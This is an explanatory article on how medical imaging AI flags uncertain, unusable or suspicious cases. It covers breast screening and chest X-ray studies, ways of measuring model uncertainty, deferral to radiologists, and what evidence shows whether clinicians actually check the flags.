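# Uncertainty and missing-data flags in medical imaging AI, and whether clinicians check them

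## What a flag from an imaging model is, and what counts as checking it

Hospitals and screening programmes use deep-learning models to help read chest X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and other medical images. Developers train these models on many past images with known diagnoses. The model produces a score for each new image, and usually a yes or no. Many systems can also attach a flag, which is a signal that staff should treat a case differently from the rest. A flag may mean that the model's result could be unreliable, that images are missing or too poor to use, or that the model has marked something suspicious. Reports often use "flag" for all three, although each calls for a different response from the clinician. Much of the evidence on how clinicians respond comes from breast screening, because two people already read every image there and later diagnoses show who was right.

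### One mammogram, from scanner to decision

In England, women between 50 and 70 get an invitation to breast screening every three years. A radiographer takes four images, two of each breast. The national guidance, *Breast screening* (updated in September 2024), requires double reading, in which two trained readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A service may hide the first reader's opinion from the second, though the paperwork sometimes reveals it. When the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to reduce false alarms. Because arbitration mostly covers women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, it can cancel an unnecessary recall but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed. Germany has a similar arrangement, the consensus conference, which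 brings together the first two readers and a head radiologist.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model alongside this routine at 12 London sites. A relay on the local network checked for new clinic lists, fetched the images, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent everything to a cloud server. The model finished its read a median of 17.7 minutes after the scan, and the first human read came after 2.08 days. Nobody acted on the model's output in that trial, but with this timing, the output could be available in live use before anyone opens the case.

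*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same model works. One component takes in all four images together, another draws boxes around possible lesions, and a third gives each box a score. The woman's score is the highest box score. If it exceeds a preset threshold, the output is "recall", and the readers see the boxes that scored above the threshold. They do not see the scores, so a box that barely crossed the threshold looks the same as one far above it.

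Kelly and colleagues list three places where a programme can use this output: beside the readers as they work, in place of one reader, or ahead of them, to sort cases into those that need one reader and those that need two. The GEMINI study also used it after the human decision. When the humans had decided against recall but the model's output favoured it, two or three senior readers looked again with the regions the model had marked as suspicious on screen (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

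### Scores, operating points and calibration

The preset line is the operating point, the score above which the model calls a case positive. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader, human or machine, calls positive. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader calls negative. Kelly and colleagues also compared the model with the first human reader on past mammograms from 115,973 women:

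| | Model | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

The sensitivities look poor because the count includes every cancer found within 39 months, and many of these may not have been visible when the patient was screened. For cancers found at that screen, the model's sensitivity was 91.3%.

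Both figures depend on the operating point. In the London trial, the team chose the starting value from mammograms taken years earlier. At that setting, the model's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3% at the two services, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team raised the operating point, and the model's recall rates in the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%. The mix of women also changed, but nobody had retrained the model. The number of flags a hospital's system produces therefore depends partly on this setting.

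Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% have the disease. A model can rank cases very well and still be poorly calibrated, because ranking requires only the right order. Kelly and colleagues found that their model's scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, so it would be a mistake to read a score of 0.2 as a one-in-five chance of cancer.

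### Three kinds of flag

A finding flag marks something the model rates as suspicious, but doesn't indicate how far to trust that rating. Google's boxes are one example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied another, a "safety net" at 12 German sites. When a radiologist calls a mammogram normal but the model rates it highly suspicious, the safety net shows an alert with the region marked.

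An uncertainty flag signals that a model's result for a case may be unreliable, and it has to be based on more than the estimated probability of disease. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, separate that probability from the stability of the estimate. They refitted a heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of its data and compared two patients whose estimated risks were 55% and 65%. The estimates for the patient at 65% varied about twice as widely, so they would flag that patient.

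*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a mammography model from Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center. The model gives every examination a malignancy score and a separate uncertainty value. It scored one 67-year-old woman's cancer at 40, too low for recall, but the uncertainty value was 0.86, high enough to send her images to two radiologists.

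An input flag is about the images, not the disease. Google's model accepts exactly four standard views. Missing or extra views, breast implants, undersized images, or a note from the first human reader that the images need retaking will each rule a case out. So a person can raise an input flag, as well as software. In Warren and colleagues' sample, these exclusions removed 4,354 of 50,000 women (8.7%), whose mammograms would still need two human readers.

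The kinds of flag are easy to confuse. Eisemann and colleagues trace the German system to an approach in which the model handles the cases it is confident about and refers uncertain ones to radiologists. The software tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations "normal", reserved the safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%, and left the rest untagged. Radiologists could still read all the examinations. A middling score indicates a kind of uncertainty, and Kompa and colleagues accept it as a reasonable measure in some settings, but it does not test whether the score itself is sound. Verboom makes this point about malignancy scores, which can be extreme and still wrong because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

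### What a flag sets off

The mildest consequence of a flag is a note to the person reading the image, as in the German safety net, where the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. A flag may instead just move a case up the queue. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, has a product class for software that prioritises urgent images for review and provides no other information from its analysis.

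A system can also withhold its result, or defer, which means giving no decision and passing the case to a clinician. The two often go together, but Kompa and colleagues would let the output stay visible while the system signals that a human should look. In Verboom's design, deferred cases get ordinary double reading, and the model decided 38% of cases without a radiologist, a share called its coverage. A flag can also lead to more data, as with "technical recall", a result category in the English guidance for women who must come back for new images.

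The choice affects whether anyone checks the flag. Deferral to double reading requires someone to read the images, whereas a note on the screen leaves that decision to the person who sees it, at the end of a long list and with a result already in view.

### What counts as a cross-check

A clinician cross-checks a model's output by going back to the images or other evidence and forming a judgement that does not simply repeat that output. Researchers cannot observe this judgement directly, so they measure whether the clinician looked again, whether the decision changed, or whether the change was correct.

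Looking is the easiest sign of checking to record. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, and again at least two weeks later without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, readers looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds more on the whole image and looked at more of the lungs. This looks like checking, but some of the extra time may reflect unfamiliarity with the task or the images, because all three radiologists did the session with boxes first. In mammography, by contrast, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is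 efficient if the cancer is in a suspicious area.

Reading time is easier to collect than gaze data. In the German programme, the median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 for untagged ones and 99 for those with a safety-net alert. Suspicious images take longer to read anyway, so the alert cannot explain all of that difference. Opening the evidence also doesn't prove that anyone weighed it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns about prescribing errors, cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice after opening enough information to see that it was wrong, which researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

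A changed decision is stronger evidence that someone exercised judgement, though the judgement may be bad. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists received a first opinion, from either a model or a colleague, on each breast of 220 women. Over 1,760 readings, they reversed the first opinion 281 times. Counting reversals alone would not separate the 213 that corrected an error from the 68 that introduced one, including 13 where the model had correctly marked a cancer.

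### Why agreement and disagreement both mislead

The rate at which clinicians agree with a model doesn't show whether they checked its output. A clinician who never looks at the images agrees every time, and so does one who examines each image carefully and finds the model right. The agreement rate also hides shared mistakes. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers left 233 wrong first opinions unchanged.

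An extreme acceptance rate can still be a warning. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept 99 results in 100 from a tool known to be 95% accurate, "we go talk to that rad". If five of those 100 results are wrong, a radiologist who accepts 99 has accepted at least four wrong ones. But a radiologist who accepts 95 hasn't necessarily caught the errors, and may have rejected five correct results and accepted all five wrong ones.

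*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and lists the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. For a yes-or-no question, the person and the model already agree in four of these, which reveal little about whether the person can tell good advice from bad. The other four are more useful because they show whether someone who started out wrong took correct advice, or whether someone who started out right rejected bad advice. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the clinician thought before the model's output appeared, and a hospital that displays the output from the start has no such record. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so their results apply less well to radiology than the classification does.

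Kelly and colleagues' figures suggest that frequent disagreement with a model does not prove a reader's independence. At 94.3% specificity, the model would recall roughly 6,500 women without cancer and 1,080 with it. A reader who dismissed every one of those recalls without opening an image would be right about six times in seven, but would miss every cancer the model had found. Real arbitrators do far better than that, but they also overrule some correct recalls. In Warren and colleagues' study, pairs of accredited readers correctly overruled 2,307 of the model's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, but also overruled 93 recalls of women who had cancer.

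### The chain from flag to better decision

For a flag to protect a patient from a model's error, four things have to happen in order:

1. The flag marks the case in which the model is wrong.
2. The clinician sees the flag.
3. The clinician looks again at the images or other evidence.
4. The clinician reaches a better decision than without the flag.

Errors can be missed at each step between the flag and a correct decision, and these losses multiply. In an invented but plausible example, a flag marks 60% of the model's errors, and clinicians notice 90% of those flags, look again in 70% of the cases they notice, and get 70% of those right. Of 100 errors, about 26 end in a correct decision. Improving one step does little if another is weak, and a study of one step doesn't show how well the others work. Flags also appear on correct results and can lead clinicians to reject them, which offsets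 some of the benefit of the 26 corrected errors.

The German safety net provides such a count for a finding flag, one meant to catch cancers that radiologists have called normal. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the net was triggered in 3,959 examinations. The alert appeared in only 2,233 of them, because it is not shown when the radiologist has already called the case suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, 541 of those led to a recall, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. Finding cancer in those 204 women is a real gain, but the counts give no outcome for the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, so we can't tell from them how many rejections were mistakes.

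For uncertainty flags, the first link in the chain needs the most scrutiny because later links can't correct a failure there. In Verboom's study, a woman of 52 had an early cancer that the model scored at 30, with an uncertainty value of 0.57, which counted as certain. Under the proposed scheme, no radiologist would have opened her images. A confident wrong result can also mislead a radiologist who does read the case. In an experiment covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the model wrongly gave the all-clear, and they spent less time looking at those cases.

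## How a model works out that it is unsure, and how to test the flag

A standard image classifier produces a score for every image, including a blurred mammogram or an X-ray of the wrong body part. The score doesn't show how reliable it is, so developers who want an uncertainty flag have to add a calculation for it. Methods range from simple arithmetic on the score to training several networks, and they miss different errors. They all have the most trouble catching confident mistakes on images unlike the training data.

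### Entropy of the score

The cheapest method needs only the score. If the score is a probability p that disease is present, its entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy measures how undecided a two-way prediction is. At p = 0.5, each of the formula's two terms is 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.98, the terms are about 0.03 and 0.11, so the entropy is about 0.14 bits. It is the same at p = 0.02 because the formula is symmetric. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which put the maximum at 0.69, so two products' cut-offs can't be compared without knowing the unit.

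High entropy tends to go with mistakes. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) plotted the entropy of their model's right and wrong predictions, and the wrong ones were more common at high entropy.

The entropy of a single score adds no information to that score. Flagging everything above 0.8 bits is the same as flagging every score between about 0.24 and 0.76. In screening, that band may also miss the scores closest to the recall threshold. If a programme recalls women at scores above 0.1, a woman at 0.09 has an entropy of only 0.44 bits and is not flagged, although a slightly different image could have changed her result. Aperstein and colleagues also tried a rule that can catch such cases. It puts a margin around each score and defers the case if the margin includes the operating point (here, 0.1).

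Neither rule helps when the score is extreme and wrong. The last step of a typical classifier converts the network's output into a number between 0 and 1, however strange the image is. If a new scanner leaves a speck on the image that the network processes like a calcification, the score might be 0.98. Its entropy would be 0.14 bits, the same as for a textbook cancer with the same score.

### Disagreement among networks and among repeated runs

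An ensemble replaces one network with several, perhaps five, which differ in their random starting values or in the cases they learn from. Developers run all of them on each new image and measure how much the scores vary. Kompa and colleagues' refitted heart-disease models work on the same principle.

The spread between networks can separate cases with the same entropy. Suppose four networks each give an image a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. If two of the networks give a second image 0.02 and the other two give it 0.98, the average and its entropy are the same, but each output is nearly certain and the outputs conflict. To tell these cases apart, researchers subtract the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of the average. The result is 0 bits for the first image and about 0.86 for the second. The first image is probably ambiguous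 in itself, while the networks disagree on the second because training did not produce a consistent reading of it.

An ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, with about 90% accuracy. If the software misread a certain phrase every time, every network trained on those labels could learn the same error and agree on the wrong diagnosis.

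Training several networks also takes a lot of computation, so many teams imitate an ensemble with a single network. They use dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and treat the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty.

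*Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* used this method on 2,303 images. The system accepted the 1,861 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 and rejected the other 442, or 19.2%. The images came from 410 patients, an average of more than five each, so the share of patients with at least one rejected image could be well above 19%.

Dropout runs are variations of one trained network, so their errors can overlap even more than those of an ensemble's members. Dropout is also random, so unless the developer fixes the random sequence, the system may flag a borderline case in one session and not in the next.

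### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Entropy, ensembles and dropout produce a number that the developer then has to interpret. In conformal prediction, the developer first chooses a tolerable error rate, then uses past cases to decide what the model may rule out.

Suppose a developer wants a model to rule out cancer in no more than 5% of the women who have it. The developer sorts 199 past cancers that the model did not train on by score, and lets the model rule out cancer only when a score is below the tenth lowest. If the next woman with cancer comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are below the cutoff, so the chance that the model rules out her cancer is 10 in 200, or 5%.

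The developer does the same with healthy women to decide when the model may rule out "no cancer". For each new case, the model then keeps one possible answer, both or neither. A case with exactly one answer counts as decided, and the rest get an uncertainty flag.

The guarantee is attractive because it holds for any kind of network, even one with poorly calibrated scores. Statisticians call it a coverage guarantee. Coverage here means the share of cases whose true answer is among the answers the model keeps as possible, not the share of cases that the model decides, which could be very small.

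The guarantee is only an average, so a 5% error rate overall could be 2% in one group of women and 15% in another. If the developer calibrates the model on all women together, it could meet a 95% guarantee while ruling out cancer in everyone, because about 99% of screened women don't have it. The argument about the 200 places also fails if the next woman comes from a different population or is scanned on a different machine, which is when a hospital most needs protection.

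*TRUST* (2026) offers a related guarantee, using an exact binomial procedure to put statistical limits on the cancer rate among mammograms that a model would dismiss without a human reader. Tight limits need a lot of data. If a model dismisses 1,000 mammograms and follow-up finds no cancer in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per 1,000 takes about 3,000 dismissals with no missed cancers.

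### Images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the image resembles the training images, instead of assessing the model's answer. In one common approach, the network converts each image into a long list of internal measurements. Developers record the usual range of these measurements for the training images, and the system flags a new image that falls too far outside it. In another approach, developers train a detector on images chosen to differ from the model's training images. *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem, using chest X-ray classification as its example.

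Out-of-distribution detection produces an input flag and is the only one of these methods aimed directly at unfamiliar images, but an unfamiliar image doesn't always get a wrong score. The detector may flag a mammogram from a new machine that the model scores correctly, and miss a rare cancer on an ordinary image to which the model gives a wrong score with high confidence. Detectors also tend to find gross mismatches, such as a hand X-ray sent to a chest model, more easily than small changes like those in image processing after a software update, which a hospital is likely to see more often.

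### How a cut-off turns the number into a flag

Someone has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a flag. AuntMinnie's *AI, radiologists match when it comes to classifying breast density* describes a tool that shows radiologists a confidence rating. Ratings above 87.4% counted as certain, those from 73.7% to 87.4% as reasonably certain, and anything lower as uncertain. Two mammograms rated 87.3% and 87.5% fall into different categories, even though their ratings are practically the same.

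If the model defers uncertain cases to clinicians, the cut-off also sets the model's coverage, which is the share of cases it handles itself. A stricter cut-off leaves the model with fewer cases and, if the uncertainty measure works, a lower error rate on them.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues measured this trade-off with the simplest kind of uncertainty, a band of middling scores. Their model scored each mammogram from 0 to 1, calling it normal below a lower cut-off and suspicious above an upper one. Mammograms that scored in between went to a radiologist, who did not see the model's classification. Eisemann and colleagues later studied the German system based on this approach in live use. CoDoC, a Google system, also uses the model's scores to learn when to defer.

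The data covered 1,193,197 past examinations from eight German screening sites. The team kept two of the sites aside for testing, and the table gives the results for those two. In the last four rows, the upper cut-off stays the same and the lower one changes. The percentage in each of those row names is the share of cancers that the lower cut-off was meant to keep from being called normal.

| | Examinations correctly called normal by the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
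|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Both, 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Both, 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

Across all mammograms, the model did worse than the average radiologist, but the combination did better than either alone. As the lower cut-off becomes more cautious, the combination finds more cancers and the radiologists have more to read. The extra reading also brings smaller gains. Going from 95% to 97% adds 1.5 points of sensitivity and reduces automation by about 11 points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.3 points of sensitivity and reduces automation by nearly 9.

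These sensitivities overstate the model's performance, because the screening programme had found every cancer in the data. A cancer that both original readers missed would not appear in the data, so confidently classing it as normal would not lower the model's measured sensitivity. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the model, funded the study.

Letting AI decide without a radiologist when it is confident is no longer only a research idea. In September 2026, Vara announced that it had received CE certification for autonomous AI in breast screening. Medical devices need this certification to be sold in the European Union. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the announcement.

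### Whose risks the cut-off reflects

In a *Nature Medicine* commentary summarised by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argue that choosing a cut-off is partly a value judgement. To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to weigh the harm of a missed disease against the harm of an unnecessary procedure. Patients weigh these harms differently, but a fixed cut-off applies one weighting to everybody.

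If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, recall makes sense when the probability of cancer is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A woman with a 5% chance of cancer should be recalled under the first weighting but not the second, and a more accurate estimate of her risk would not settle which weighting is right for her.

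Birch and his co-authors want clinicians to receive either the probability itself or a recommendation that accounts for the patient's attitude to risk. Patients could describe that attitude in a questionnaire, much as investors do. The authors also surveyed US patient-advocacy groups, and most respondents worried that a reader or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their images from them.

The proposal is hard to carry out. It needs calibrated probabilities, and Kelly and colleagues found that the scores from Google's mammography model are not calibrated. Those who proposed it accept that a questionnaire's wording could sway the answers, that some patients have no settled preference, and that a sensible default is still needed. Still, their argument is sound within its limits, and it applies to uncertainty cut-offs as well as operating points, because a developer who decides which mammograms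 no radiologist will open also decides how much risk of a missed cancer is acceptable.

### The Dutch screening study

Verboom and colleagues tested whether their mammography model's separate uncertainty value could identify the examinations the model could handle alone. RSNA reports that they used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, taken between 2003 and 2018 at a screening unit in Utrecht, the Netherlands. They split the women into two equal groups, chose the cut-offs on one and tested them on the other.

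The model finds suspicious regions, classifies each one, and combines the results into a malignancy score for the whole examination. The team compared eight uncertainty measures, as HealthDay (2025) also notes. Some were calculated from repeated dropout runs and others directly from the output probability, using either the most suspicious region or all regions. The best was the entropy of the mean malignancy score of the most suspicious region. Measures that were simple to compute did at least as well as more complex ones, so computing effort is a weak reason for a vendor to leave uncertainty out.

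When the uncertainty value was low, the malignancy score alone decided whether to recall the woman. Two radiologists read the rest.

| | Hybrid reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 61.9% | 100% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The last two rows are rates per 1,000. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* prints them as percentages, which would mean that almost a quarter of all women were recalled.

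The uncertainty value separated the examinations the model reads well from those it reads less well. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.96 on the examinations classed as certain and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen examination with cancer above a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

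This worked even though the model was weaker than a radiologist overall. At the same specificity as a single radiologist, the model found 62.1% of cancers, compared with 69.2% for the radiologist, according to AJMC, an American managed-care journal. Working alone, the model would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find as many cancers as double reading.

Verboom and colleagues also tried ignoring the uncertainty value and sending radiologists only the examinations with the highest malignancy scores. They then had to send 91.1% of examinations to match double reading. This is good evidence that the uncertainty value helped, but a comparison with a single cut-off doesn't show how well Leibig and colleagues' pair of cut-offs would have done on the same mammograms.

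Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, but cancer was about equally common in uncertain and certain examinations (8.6 and 9.8 per 1,000). A radiologist who received a deferred mammogram would therefore have no reason to think it more suspicious than usual. In practice, an uncertainty flag differs from a finding flag in this way, and a display that uses the same red box for both would obscure the difference.

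Radiologists "also made more mistakes" on examinations where the model was less certain, Verboom told Allegretto. Double reading found 88.9% of the cancers in the certain group and 72.3% of all cancers. Given how common cancer was in each group, it must have found only about 61% in the uncertain group. Radiologists still did better than the model on the uncertain examinations, so it made sense to defer those to radiologists, but an uncertainty flag alone won't make them easier to read.

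The model still made mistakes when it was confident. At the radiologists' specificity, it found 85.4% of the cancers in the certain group and missed about one in seven, although double reading also missed one in nine. Baltzer's (2025) editorial on the study, *When AI Knows Its Limits*, therefore overstates the model's accuracy when it calls the output "consistently accurate" for cases that needed no second look (quoted in Allegretto).

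Only one screen-detected cancer would have been missed because of a confident result, in a 52-year-old woman with an uncertainty value of 0.57. For a two-way prediction, 0.57 bits corresponds to a probability of about 13% in her most suspicious region, so the "certain" category included cases that were not clearly negative.

The uncertainty value also covers only the stage that classifies regions. If the earlier stage fails to mark a cancer as a region, that cancer gets no uncertainty value. The team left the earlier stage out of the calculation because they had set it to be highly sensitive, but it can still miss cancers. All the images came from one screening unit and one make of machine. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

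Among the women recalled under the hybrid strategy, 19% would have had no radiologist involved, and Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* (2025) quotes the team suggesting a modified version in which the model alone handles only examinations with low scores and high certainty. This would add little reading, because 19% of the recalls is only four or five women per 1,000 screened, but it would not help a woman whose cancer the model had dismissed with high certainty.

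### Chest X-rays, and what happens at another hospital

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, and a model may be certain about one and undecided about another. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a *Scientific Reports* study of a model that defers individual findings. The model calculates the entropy for each condition and gives no answer on that condition if the entropy is above a cut-off.

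When the model answered 70% of cases in the NIH collection, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for all four conditions. The corresponding error fell by 25% to 36%, and the improvement held up when the researchers tested the model on other collections. These gains apply only to the cases the model answered. Radiologists would have to read the remaining 30%, and the final error rate depends on how well they do it.

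Aperstein and colleagues' 2025 preprint appears to describe an earlier version of this work, with the same type of network, the same entropy rule and the same three public collections. It shows how differently one method can behave on images from different places:

| Collection | Predictions deferred | Change in AUC on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 1% to 3% | Up slightly for all four conditions |
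| PadChest | 15% to 36% | Up for three conditions, down for one |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 25% to 46% | Up for one condition, down for three |

The worst result was for consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material. The model deferred 43% of its consolidation predictions on the NIH images, and the AUC on the remainder fell from 73.3% to 68.0%. A hospital with that result would be giving its radiologists much more work while keeping the model's less accurate predictions. The journal study's gains on the same collection are for a different measure, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but a buyer would want both measures.

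The number of deferrals was just as hard to predict. The team chose the cut-offs with a default limit of 25% deferrals, but all four conditions exceeded it on the NIH images. For oedema, excess fluid in the lungs, the cut-off was so close to the maximum that the model deferred only scores between about 0.42 and 0.58. Even so, 29% of the NIH predictions fell in that range, compared with under 1% in an even narrower range for MIMIC-CXR. A cut-off that produces a manageable number of uncertainty flags at one hospital may produce too many at another.

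The preprint also describes a rule that buyers should watch out for, which accepts a whole image if the model is confident about at least one condition. An X-ray could pass because the model was confident that there was no oedema, even though it was uncertain about consolidation. A statement that the model was confident about an image can therefore mean very little unless the vendor specifies which finding.

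### Tests a buyer should ask for

A vendor can truthfully report that an uncertainty flag cuts errors by a third when most errors still get through. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) gives enough detail to see both facts. The model classified 1,000 brain scan images, and the rule withheld 18 of its answers:

| | Images | Wrong answers | Error rate |
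|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and withheld | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Not flagged | 982 | 22 | 2.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

A buyer should ask for this table. The error rate is about 30 times as high among flagged cases as among unflagged ones, so a clinician who sees an uncertainty flag has good reason to look again. But the flag caught only 12 of the 34 errors (35%), and the other 22 reached the user without a warning. With so few errors, the true share caught could be anywhere from 21% to 52%.

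The share of errors caught is hard to interpret without the share of cases flagged. Flagging 1.8% of images at random would catch about 1.8% of errors, so catching 35% is impressive. A system that deferred 62% of cases at random would catch about 62% of its errors, so a vendor who advertised that figure would not have shown that its flag works better than chance.

Test results should show missed disease and false alarms in separate tables. In screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, false alarms usually far outnumber missed cancers, so an uncertainty flag could catch most of a model's errors but hardly any of the cancers it missed. The buyer should also ask how the vendor established the right answers. If the labels are only 90% accurate, like those in the NIH collection, some of the "errors" will be correct answers marked wrong.

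Overall accuracy cannot replace these tests. The technology news site The Decoder reported on a 2026 test of general-purpose AI models on 200 radiology cases, in which "I don't know" scored zero and a confident wrong answer scored below zero. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers, but Claude Fable 5 came first on the main measure, which accounted for confident mistakes.

The same tables should exist for each patient group and type of equipment. Verboom and colleagues' result makes breast density an obvious place to start, and density readings depend partly on the machine. In Norwegian screening, 6.7% of examinations from Hologic machines fell into the highest density category, compared with 3.3% from Siemens machines, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*. A hospital's rate of uncertainty flags might therefore change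 just because it switched supplier.

Leibig and colleagues reported results by density, lesion size, screening site and three manufacturers, and found no group in which their combined approach significantly lowered sensitivity. But they left out machines from other manufacturers, which had supplied 12.3% of the images, so a hospital using one of those machines can't tell from the breakdown how the approach performs on its equipment.

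Finally, the vendor should fix the cut-off before the test and show results from a hospital that had no part in choosing it. Verboom and colleagues set their cut-offs on one group of women and tested them on another, which guards against cut-offs that happen to suit only the first group, but both groups came from the same unit. Leibig and colleagues' test is stronger because it used two outside sites.

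### Why old mammograms cannot show how clinicians will read deferred cases

The Dutch and German studies were simulations. For each deferred examination, the researchers assumed that radiologists would make the same decisions they had recorded years earlier. But those radiologists had read the mammograms in an ordinary list, with no model involved and no sign that a case was difficult.

Deferral would send the clearest cases to the model and leave radiologists to spend their sessions on the rest, where double reading found only about six in ten cancers. Radiologists might slow down and do better because they would know that the model had been unsure about every case. They might also tire sooner, or start to ignore uncertainty flags that mostly turn out to mean nothing. The old decisions are consistent with all of these outcomes, and only experiments that show readers an uncertainty flag can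 begin to establish which would occur.

For their simulation, Leibig and colleagues had to go further and assume that radiologists would accept every confident result from the model, including normal results for women with cancer and warnings about healthy women. Real radiologists would correct some of those mistakes, which would improve on the simulated results. But they would also reject some correct warnings, as radiologists in the German programme may have done with some of the safety-net alerts.

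The time saved is uncertain for similar reasons. Taking 38% of examinations away from radiologists saves less than 38% of their time if those examinations are quicker to read than the rest. In the German programme, examinations that the software tagged normal took about half as long to read as untagged ones. Verboom and colleagues did not measure reading time, and are planning a prospective study of their approach.

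## What Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA report about uncertainty in their imaging models

Google's CoDoC decides which cases a model should pass to clinicians, while Google's mammography model gives a decision without a measure of its reliability. NVIDIA's recent models write an interpretation of the scan in ordinary sentences, including any uncertainty. This comparison leaves out Microsoft's imaging models, which include MedImageInsight and models that draft chest X-ray reports, so it does not show whether they have an uncertainty measure.

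### How CoDoC chooses between the model and the clinician

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) as an add-on for models that a hospital can use but cannot alter. CoDoC never receives the medical image. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) lists the three facts it needs about each past case for training: the model's score, the clinician's reading of the image, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease.

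When CoDoC receives a new patient's score, it either accepts the model's decision or defers the case to clinicians. They read deferred images as usual, without seeing any AI output, warning or uncertainty value.

CoDoC's decision depends on whether clinicians have done better than the model at similar scores, whereas entropy depends on how undecided the model is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a set of past mammograms includes 500 women with cancer and 50,000 without. In one narrow band of scores, just below the operating point, the model would call every mammogram normal. Twenty women in that band had cancer, and clinicians recalled 14 of them, along with 60 healthy women. Deferring the band to clinicians would therefore catch 14 cancers that the model would have missed, raising sensitivity by 2.8 points (14 of 500). The 60 false alarms would lower specificity by 0.12 points (60 of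 50,000).

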